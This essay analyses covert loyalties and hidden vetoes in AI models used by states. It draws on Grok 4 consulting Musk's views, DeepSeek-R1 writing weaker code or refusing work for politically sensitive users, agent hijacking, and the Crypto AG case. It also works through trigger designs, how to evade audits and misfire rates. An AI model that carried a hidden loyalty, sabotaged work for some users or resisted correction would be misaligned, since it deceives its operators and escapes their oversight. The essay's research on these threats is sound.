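The incident shows that one person inside an AI company can get past its controls, at least for a short time. It is much weaker evidence that someone could hide a loyalty in a model's weights. A system prompt is plain text, so anyone who can open it can read the instruction. A ministry that runs its own copy of a model also writes its own prompt, so a change to the company's prompt would not affect the ministry's copy.

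In July 2025 users noticed that a new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when asked for its opinion on a contested subject such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said this was unintended. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that as an xAI product it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to discourage this behavior.

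That explanation is plausible, because a model that can identify its developer and has a search tool could develop the habit without anyone training it to. But outsiders could not check whether xAI's training had rewarded agreement with Musk, so they had to rely on the company's account.

Grok 4 favoured an identifiable principal, Elon Musk, and judged for itself when his views were relevant. If xAI had intended this and kept it secret, the behaviour would have fitted the definition of a hidden loyalty quite well. But it was poorly hidden, since users could see the model searching for Musk's views. A model that had learned his opinions in training would not need to look them up, so users would have much less to notice.

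### DeepSeek and politically sensitive customers

Tests of a Chinese model come closer to the situation of a ministry that runs a model on its own hardware. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 directly, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app. The model received 50 programming tasks, with instructions that varied in an irrelevant phrase, such as a statement that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. Each task ran five times with each of 121 variants, which produced 30,250 answers. Another language model judged how secure the code was, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy when compared with a person's independent scores for 85 of the answers.

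When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 19 percent when the instructions included no such phrase. This is a relative increase of about 43 percent.

That example is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variant produced only 250 answers, so the difference amounts to about 20 programs, and a rough 95 percent interval for it runs from 1 to 16 percentage points. With 121 variants, chance alone would produce a few differences of this size. CrowdStrike found significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. But six of the eight places, groups and disputes it tested are sensitive subjects in China, so chance findings would mostly have involved sensitive subjects too.

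The refusals are harder to dismiss. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then answered only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran only the weights, so the refusals had to come from the weights. It calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch".

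This is probably the closest thing to a covert veto that people have observed in released models. A model running on the operator's own computers recognises whom the work is for and withholds it, without any contact with the developer. But the operator can see the refusal and switch to another supplier. The refusal also has a public reason, since Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity.

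The weak code is less visible to a customer. When the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, R1 produced a working application with user accounts and an administrator's page but left out the login checks, so anyone could open that page. When they repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35 percent of the versions stored passwords insecurely. A website for a football fan club also had some flaws, but none as serious.

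CrowdStrike says it cannot determine the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead. Training the model to follow the party's positions may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things and so to behave badly when they came up. If this hypothesis is right, DeepSeek intended the political training but not its effect on the code, so the flaws would not count as a hidden loyalty.

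CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model showed largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. A bias that appears in many situations can evidently pass to a model with different starting weights, so an owner who trains a fresh model on the old one's answers may not get rid of a loyalty.

### Slants that depend on the language

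The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, V3.1, the newest of the three, repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

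The difference between languages was larger in a later test of another Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish-speaking ministry that tested the model only in Spanish would therefore have found almost nothing. The language works rather like a trigger here, though nobody need have planned it, because a model learns each language from different texts and the Chinese ones are subject to censorship.

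CAISI is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese technology. It is part of the Commerce Department, and when it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to declare that "American AI dominates". The slant it reported in DeepSeek's models is easy to believe because Chinese law more or less requires it, and for the same reason it doesn't suggest a secret purpose.

The DeepSeek evaluation also tested hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in the material an AI agent is working on. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. Nothing in the evaluation suggests that DeepSeek wanted this. But a developer that wanted access to its customers' systems could neglect this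 kind of security, and it would be very hard to prove that the neglect was deliberate.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic told the courts

In March 2026 the US government argued in a California court that Anthropic might interfere with a model the military was already using. Its lawyers wrote that AI systems are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", in a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. They argued that Anthropic could switch its model off or "preemptively alter" how it behaved.

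Anthropic replied that it could not do so once a model was in service. According to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026), Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, said that Anthropic's staff could not log in to the Pentagon's systems, that there was no backdoor or remote kill switch, and that any update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. In April the company told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into its deployed technology and no kill switch for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

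The Pentagon can check part of this. It controls the network with the cloud provider, so it can find out whether Anthropic has a connection to the model and whether anyone has replaced the files.

It cannot check the denial of a backdoor the same way. Ramasamy could report only what he and his colleagues knew, and an insider who had planted a loyalty would have hidden it from them. Approving updates and testing the model before deployment would not rule out a backdoor either.

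The government's word "preemptively" covers this possibility, since a developer could alter a model before delivering it. However, in the quoted passage the government describes what Anthropic could attempt and does not allege that the company had tampered with Claude.

The case also illustrates that even a powerful buyer may have few alternatives. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. If so, the Pentagon had no comparable model there to check Claude's work or replace Claude at short notice.

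### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines rather than AI systems, is a confirmed case of a supplier that secretly served someone other than its customers. Boris Hagelin, a Swede, founded the company in Switzerland in 1952. Swissinfo reports that its first Swiss-made machine was so good that American intelligence had a special manual produced that led certain customers to use codes that were easy to break.

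A manual can weaken a good machine because the security depends on the settings. Machines of this general type produce a long series of key numbers and combine each with one letter of the message. In a simple version, with the letters numbered from 0 to 25,

*c* = *m* + *k* (mod 26)

where *m* is the letter, *k* the key number and *c* the letter that the operator sends. If the settings make the key repeat too soon, two stretches of text will share the same key. An eavesdropper can then subtract one from the other, and *k* cancels out:

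*c*₁ − *c*₂ = *m*₁ − *m*₂ (mod 26)

What remains depends only on the two messages, and a code-breaker can often work out both from it. The operator notices nothing wrong, because the coded text still looks like gibberish and the recipient can still decode it.

In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They rigged its equipment so that they could easily read customers' messages, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. They owned it together until about 1993, and the CIA alone owned it until about 2018. They held it through bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificates, and supposedly not even the managers knew who the owners were. Customers therefore could not rely on the company's assurances, even if the managers believed them.

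Crypto AG supplied about 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American governments. Many of its customers needed to communicate secretly with their embassies and armed forces but did not make good cipher machines, and a company from neutral Switzerland probably seemed a safe choice. The Soviet Union and China were never customers. This suggests that the states most exposed to hidden loyalties in AI enforcers would be those that cannot build a capable model and have to trust someone else's.

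Suspicion alone did not expose the operation. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for about nine months, but he knew nothing about the secret owners. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* reports that Cold War papers the United States declassified in 2015 showed the company had helped the Americans and the British by sharing information about the machines it sold to other countries. The papers did not reveal who owned the company.

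Proof came only in February 2020, when journalists published an account based on a classified internal CIA history. That was 50 years after the purchase and about 28 years after Bühler's arrest. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that a Swiss parliamentary committee then investigated for nine months. The committee concluded that Swiss intelligence had known of the CIA's role since 1993, had later worked with the Americans to gather information abroad, and had not told the responsible minister.

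The secret came out through the records of those who had rigged the machines. Any flaws that governments had found earlier by examining their machines had not led to public proof of who was responsible. The exposure did not immediately take the equipment out of use. The Daily Herald reported that more than a dozen countries were still using Crypto's products, although its shareholders had liquidated the company in 2018.

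The Crypto AG case shows that intelligence services will go to great trouble to control a supplier and can keep the secret for decades. We can't infer from it how common such operations are, because unexposed ones are missing from the record. The machines also only needed weak encryption to allow eavesdropping. A veto is harder to build in, because a disloyal enforcer has to recognise the right moment and act differently.

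### How model weights differ from cipher machines

An expert can work out a cipher machine's fixed method by taking the machine apart. A weak method is weak for every message, so the examiner doesn't have to guess a trigger. Crypto AG's customers could in principle have found the flaw if they had employed cryptanalysts as good as those who put it there.

Examiners can inspect part of an AI model in a similar way. Microsoft distinguishes a model's weights from the code that runs them. Someone can hide ordinary malware in the code or the model file so that it starts when the operator loads the model, but existing security tools can search for it. An examiner can write down the method a cipher machine's mechanism uses and check it, but cannot do the same with a model's weights.

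Even a trigger that an auditor finds may have an innocent purpose, unlike a cipher machine's weakening of its owner's messages. One such purpose is fingerprinting, in which the model is typically trained to give a peculiar answer to a secret question so that the developer can recognise a stolen copy. Microsoft notes that its scanner can miss fingerprinting triggers. An auditor who did find one would have discovered a deliberate, undisclosed backdoor that involved no disloyalty.

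Buyers of cipher machines and AI models can alter what they bought, but perhaps not in a way that removes the hidden access. Crypto AG's customers could choose new keys as often as they liked, but the encryption method stayed weak. A ministry can likewise fine-tune a model for its own purposes and still leave a planted behaviour in place. The ministry has far more freedom than the owner of a cipher machine, because it can change any weight and test drastic changes on spare copies without risking the one in service, but it does not know which weights to change.

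Replacing a model is technically easier than replacing cipher machines. Cipher machines have to match at both ends, so a foreign ministry that distrusts its machines must replace them in every embassy it wants to reach. A ministry can load a different model onto its existing computers within hours, if another supplier will sell it one and its other software works with the replacement.

States will also want to replace AI models much more often than cipher machines, which could serve for many years. A leading model is out of date within about a year. Each new version gives the developer another chance to plant a loyalty, but replacing a model removes any loyalty that the new version does not inherit.

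Old copies of the weights could also help to prove what happened, because a planted behaviour stays in every saved copy, including those the ministry has retired. If someone at the developer leaked the trigger years later, any government that had kept the files could enter the trigger and see what the model did. By contrast, an eavesdropper who read a Crypto AG customer's messages left no trace in the customer's machine.

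## Whether a hidden veto could be used and whether it would restrain anyone

Investigators may be able to use saved copies of a model to prove years later what it would have done, but a veto holder needs the planted behaviour to work on a particular day, in machines he can no longer reach. The enforcer has to receive his signal or recognise the situation, then act in a way that stops the operation, and it must not have revealed its hidden loyalty earlier.

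Suppose the loyalty has a 70 percent chance of staying undiscovered until the developer uses the veto, the signal has an 80 percent chance of getting through, and the enforcer has a 70 percent chance of responding to it. Multiplying these gives the veto about a 39 percent chance of working.

The veto also has to stop enough of the force. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other troops from intervening. If a veto stops 9,000 of a ruler's 10,000 armed machines, the remaining 1,000 may be enough. But copies of one model tend to respond alike, so in the same situation nearly all of them may stop, or hardly any.

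### A password, a date or the model's own judgement

| What sets off the veto | Reach into an isolated network | Holder's control over timing | Main risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password in ordinary inputs | Only where outsiders' material gets in | Good, if the message arrives | Accidental matches beforehand, logs afterwards |
| A date | Complete, if the clock is right | None after delivery | Testers can move the clock forward |
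| The model's judgement of events | Good, if the model learns what is happening | None after delivery | Realistic rehearsals |

An AI enforcer's job is to watch outsiders, so a ruler cannot completely isolate it from them. A surveillance model reads what citizens write, and a drone films the signs they hold up, so the veto holder could get a password to either one without any connection to the ministry. But he doesn't know which inputs reach which models, or whether other software filters or summarises them first, and he gets no confirmation that the password has arrived.

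In Forethought's research note, Davidson points out that an operator can trust the outputs of a password-triggered model as long as the password is absent. So a ruler has good reason to filter or reword the enforcer's inputs, though this would also remove details it needs. After the veto has worked once, the ministry's logs contain the password, and a bystander may be able to copy it. A burglar could then use it to disable a police robot. A digital signature would prevent such copying, but it works only if it reaches the enforcer unaltered.

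A trigger date requires no message and affects every unit at once. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists time-triggered activation among the national-security risks of poisoned data. But the ruler controls the clock on a closed network. Testing each date in the next ten years 20 times would take about 73,000 runs. If the behaviour continues once it starts, a few tests with the clock set far ahead might expose it.

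The holder would also have to guess years in advance when a coup will happen, and if he guesses wrong he disables a lawful police force. A date works better as an expiry, where the enforcer stops working unless the ministry installs a new version by then. The developer could then reconsider whether to supply the customer at each renewal. It has little reason to hide an expiry, since it could put one openly in the contract.

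A model that relies on its own judgement can act without receiving a message or knowing the time, because the order to arrest a parliament is itself the trigger. However, the ruler decides what the model is told. He can hide the plan by giving each unit only one name and address, or he can include a forged court ruling. Forethought expects that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military AI systems to support a coup. It is discussing systems that openly follow the law, but a model with a hidden loyalty could be fooled the same way.

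Auditors might also find traces of a hidden loyalty in a model's activations. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a model which keeps looking for chances to help its principal has to reason about them even when it decides to do nothing. Searching for that reasoning is a proposal for research, and a narrow loyalty may involve much less of it.

A broad loyalty has a further problem on an isolated network. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model probably needs ongoing communication with its principal, whose interests can change. It also needs to recognise the principal, perhaps by a password, by knowledge that only he has, or by his writing style. A disconnected copy would have to rely on what it knew at delivery, so it might go on obstructing the ruler even if the principal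 had since made peace with him.

Defenders can also exploit recognition by impersonating the principal and seeing how the model reacts. A ruler who controls every message into the network is well placed to do this, if he suspects the right person. A narrow veto that obstructs any arrest of a parliament avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on a message from anyone.

### The arithmetic of misfires

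Suppose a state has 10,000 AI enforcers and each makes 100 decisions a day, or a million in total. If the planted behaviour misfires once in 100,000 decisions, the force acts strangely ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year.

The published measurements come nowhere near that level of precision. The models with near misses in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* misfired in up to 1 in 40 conversations about the wrong situation and up to 1 in 100 about the wrong politician. At 1 in 100, the force would commit 10,000 strange acts a day. But that comparison is too harsh, because those conversations were near misses and most police decisions would not be. A better estimate separates the two kinds of decision:

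misfires per day = decisions × [*s* · *r*(near miss) + (1 − *s*) · *r*(ordinary)]

Here *s* is the share of decisions that resemble the trigger, and each *r* is a misfire rate. If one decision in 10,000 is a near miss, such as the lawful arrest of a corrupt minister, and one near miss in 40 causes a misfire, the force commits 2.5 strange acts a day. That is about 900 a year, even if ordinary decisions never cause any.

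A planter would also struggle to confirm that a misfire rate is low enough. If *n* independent trials produce no misfires, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A hundred clean trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. A developer can simulate that many decisions, but only in situations it thinks of. The force of 10,000 units would make that many real decisions in about seven hours.

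The misfires might still go unnoticed for some time. If an honest model makes a mistake once in 1,000 decisions, the force makes about 1,000 mistakes a day. That number commonly varies by about 30 by chance, so ten more mistakes from misfires would not stand out. Investigators are more likely to notice a pattern, such as the same odd output each time or mistakes that always help the same person.

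Suppose they trace only one misfire in 10,000 to a hidden loyalty. At 3,650 misfires a year, the loyalty has about a 69 percent chance of going undetected for one year (e^−0.365) and about a 16 percent chance of going undetected for five. A veto meant for an emergency may have to stay hidden for more than five years.

These figures assume that misfires are spread evenly over time. But all the units have the same weights, and an approximate match to the password may trigger them. A popular slogan that happened to resemble it could stop thousands of machines in one afternoon, which would attract far more attention than ten small failures a day.

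### Why an unknown veto cannot deter

Stopping a coup is different from deterring one. Suppose a ruler would gain *G* from a successful coup and lose *L* from a failed one, and he believes that his enforcers will fail him with probability *q*. If he only weighs the expected outcome, he goes ahead when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If he would lose three times as much from failure as he would gain from success, he goes ahead whenever he believes the risk of failure is below 25 percent. Because his decision depends on the risk he perceives rather than the true risk, a veto certain to stop him has no effect on it if he has never heard of the veto.

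The economist Thomas Schelling writes in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "both the threat and the commitment have to be communicated". He describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more. If the seller sees the bet, he knows that the buyer has no reason to raise his offer. A secret bet would still bind the buyer but would not influence the seller.

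A loyalty that depends on the model's own judgement is a very firm commitment, because the developer cannot call it off after delivery. To work as a threat, it would only need to be communicated. Schelling also argues that the more certain a threatened act is, the less likely anyone will have to carry it out. A developer who keeps the veto secret gives up the chance that the threat alone would make using it unnecessary.

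The Cold War had similar cases. LaMonica's *Invisible Stop Signs* discusses the Soviet submarine B-59. American forces did not know it carried nuclear weapons, and the weapons did not deter them from taking hostile action against it. The Soviet Union also built an automatic system for nuclear retaliation. In an article excerpted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a journalist told former CIA director James Woolsey about this "doomsday device", and he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

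### Revealing the veto

The holder could give up secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains why this is difficult when an opponent can counter a capability he knows about. He may not believe a mere announcement, but a demonstration lets him develop a countermeasure. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

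A ruler can counter a covert veto by replacing the model, so whether revealing the veto deters him depends on whether he has another supplier. This fits what Green and Long (2020) found in *Conceal or Reveal*: states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they may be able to duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can counter it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) likewise attribute the open display of nuclear weapons partly to the lack of effective countermeasures to a nuclear attack.

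Sometimes an owner can reveal what a capability does without revealing how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but misled them about the technology. The holder of a signature-based backdoor could similarly stop one robot in public without giving away the next signature. But the ruler would then know to block the inputs or replace the model, so the demonstration would deter him only until he could do one or the other.

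The developer could also wait until the ruler has begun his coup and then tell him that his enforcers will not obey. According to CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, one reason states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis is to substitute for direct military action. A late warning might persuade the ruler to back down before anyone was hurt, and he would have little time to replace the enforcers. But he might think the warning was a bluff. In Schelling's account, a person can protect himself from a threat by acting before he receives it or by making himself unreachable. A ruler who has cut his own communications during a coup may already be unreachable.

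Keeping the veto secret until the last moment can be dangerous. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that in a nuclear crisis, cyber operations against an opponent's weapons or command systems undermine deterrence and make war more likely. A hidden veto has a similar effect because the ruler thinks his forces are more reliable than they are. He may order an attack he would not have risked if he had known about the veto, and people may die before his machines stop.

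### Whether suspicion is enough

Suspicion might make up for some of the missing communication. Rulers who know that developers can plant loyalties may be more cautious even if no developer admits to having done so. A known potential can help deter. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* begins with Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general who publicised his country's industrial and technological capacity in 1977. By then Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing plant with which it might have started a nuclear weapons programme.

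Uncertainty about their own strength can also discourage rulers from pursuing a project. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) presents a formal model inspired by Stuxnet, the computer virus used against Iran's nuclear programme. In the model, one state secretly attacks another's project to worsen the other's information about its chance of success, in the hope that it will give up. A ruler who couldn't tell whether his police machines would obey him might similarly give up on governing by machine.

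But this argument does not support planting a loyalty. If the ruler cannot tell a disloyal model from an honest one, he has the same reason to worry about both. Published research on the danger should therefore make him as cautious as a real veto would, without anyone having to deceive him. And suspicion restrains him only if it raises *q* in the earlier formula above his limit. If he accepts any risk below 25 percent, a suspected risk of 10 percent won't stop him.

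He can also respond to suspicion by changing supplier, perhaps to one that has promised him obedience, or by training a weaker model of his own, without becoming more cautious about a coup. Either choice may leave him with enforcers that have no hidden veto and don't openly refuse orders. The Pentagon, for example, did not give up military AI when it began to distrust Anthropic.

The ruler could instead keep human enforcers, who can still refuse an order. This is the best outcome for people who fear automated repression, but a ruler who doubts that human officers would support him has the most reason to avoid it. He might use a few trusted people at the most important points and machines elsewhere.

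Lawful governments would have the same doubts about their suppliers, so a democracy that needs AI to defend itself might delay a useful system or buy a worse one.

### After the first use

A veto can probably work only once against a ruler who survives it. His staff can use the failed machines' logs and weights to replay what happened, then replace the model. One use may be enough if the coup collapses and he loses power. But if he keeps a few loyal human units, he may recover and know whom to blame.

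The holder therefore has a reason to save the veto for an extreme case. Banerjee writes in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that a secretly loyal AI would by default do best to behave well for a long time and act only when it had enough leverage. A holder who followed this strategy would leave the veto unused while the same machines arrested journalists one at a time. Each arrest may seem too small to justify losing the veto, although together they may matter as much as a coup.

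Discovery would also affect other customers, since the developer may have sold the same weights to many states. These states would have to withdraw their enforcers quickly or keep using machines they knew someone else could stop. Criminals and hostile states might get the trigger too. Customers would have little reason to believe the developer's other assurances, including true ones about safety.

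The developer might claim the loyalty was an accident. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* suggests that if accidental loyalties are common, deliberate ones are somewhat easier to pass off as accidents. A model that merely favours its company's well-known chief executive might justify investigating the model further, but not the executive. A loyalty that seems designed to stay hidden would be more incriminating, and a good covert veto would fit that description because it has to avoid notice until the ruler gives a particular order.

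### Who holds the key

The person who can set off a password or signature may not be the person who planted it, and may have a different purpose.

A developer could split the key among five board members so that no one person controlled it. Cryptographers can split a key so that any three of the five parts reconstruct it but two reveal nothing about it. However, all five members would know that the veto exists. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak within ten years would be about 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The board would also have to meet and agree while the coup was under way.

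If one executive controlled the veto, he could keep the secret better and act faster, but his judgement would be the only safeguard. He might use the veto to protect a parliament, a business contract or himself. If he lives in the ruler's country, the ruler can also arrest him and demand the key.

Anyone who stole the key would have the same power as the company. The company could change a stolen key on its own servers, but not one it had trained into copies of the model on disconnected machines. It would have to either warn its customers, and so admit what it did, or leave their police forces exposed to the thief.

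The developer's home government might compel it to hand over or use the key. Foreign customers' enforcers would then answer to another state, as the cipher machines Crypto AG sold its customers served foreign intelligence services. This could happen even if the developer had planted the veto with good intentions.

The harm a thief can do with a stolen key depends on what the key does. If it only makes machines refuse orders, he can leave a country without police or defence. If it makes them change sides, he can also use them to seize power. A loyalty that relies on the model's judgement has no key to steal, but nobody can correct it or call it off, so its standards stay as its planter set them.

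### Whether a hidden brake could be justified

Some people might defend a covert veto as a substitute for the soldier who refuses to shoot. A ruler can demand the removal of any refusal that he knows about, so perhaps only a hidden one would survive. And if he is planning to overthrow the constitution, it is hard to see why the developer owes him honesty.

This is a serious argument, at least for a veto that can only make machines refuse to take part in a coup. But in an army, the power to refuse is spread across thousands of people who decide separately, and a coup is in trouble if enough of them refuse. A covert veto gives that power to one person or a small group, whom the public did not choose and cannot remove.

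Forethought treats secret loyalties as a way to seize power, and in one of its invented scenarios the developer starts with a protective motive. Nathan Reeves leads a US government project to build superintelligence and fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. On the advice of an AI system, he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, declares himself head of state and promises a "more rational governance structure".

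The scenario illustrates that outsiders couldn't tell a veto planted as a safeguard from preparation for a coup, though it isn't evidence that a well-meaning planter would behave like Reeves. In both cases, someone deceives the buyer and gets a hidden behaviour past the auditors. If they weaken the audits to do it, they also make it easier for the next planter, whatever his motives. A refuse-only veto would be less dangerous than Reeves's robots, but the public would have to trust that its holder had planted nothing more. These objections seem stronger than the case for secrecy, particularly since a secret veto can't deter anyone.

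### Openly declared refusals

Forethought recommends that developers openly adopt rules against helping with coups, in their model specs and terms of service for government contracts. It also recommends that AI systems follow the law and that those doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties. Legislators can read such rules before a purchase, testers can check whether the model follows them, and citizens can object if the rules are too strict or too weak.

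A declared refusal can also deter. Schelling mentions trucks with the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". A robber who believes the sign has no reason to threaten the driver. A ruler who knows that his enforcers will refuse to arrest a parliament may likewise decide not to give the order. He also has less reason to coerce the developer's staff if they cannot change the copies he already has.

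Rules for when an AI system should refuse orders are hard to write. Forethought asks what the system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it has too little information to judge. Militaries may also be reluctant to let machines refuse orders that a commander insists are lawful. Anyone who plants a hidden loyalty based on judgement has to answer the same questions alone, and nobody else can find a mistake before it matters.

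The main weakness of a declared refusal is that the ruler knows what to remove, which makes retraining more likely to work. But he needs engineers to do the retraining, and a ministry's sudden request for police machines that will arrest legislators may warn others while they can still act.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It argues that safeguards are harder to remove if they are efficient and people find the case for them convincing, and that some leaders might consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. It also recommends buying military AI from several providers and ensuring that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. These limits don't depend on one model's refusals, though a ruler who already controls the whole state could ignore them.

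A state could also have an open veto. The law could, for example, require signatures from parliament and a court before armed machines accept certain orders. The ruler would know about the requirement, the public would know who held the signing keys, and officials could replace a stolen key through an agreed procedure. Someone with full control of the machines could still remove the check, so the law would have to divide that control as well.

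Developers might try to make published refusals harder to train away. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee asks whether a model could learn to resist having a secret loyalty inserted, and says he is unsure. Training a model to keep its published refusals would raise a similar problem. A model that resisted a ruler who wanted to remove a safeguard might also resist a lawful government that wanted to correct a mistake in one.
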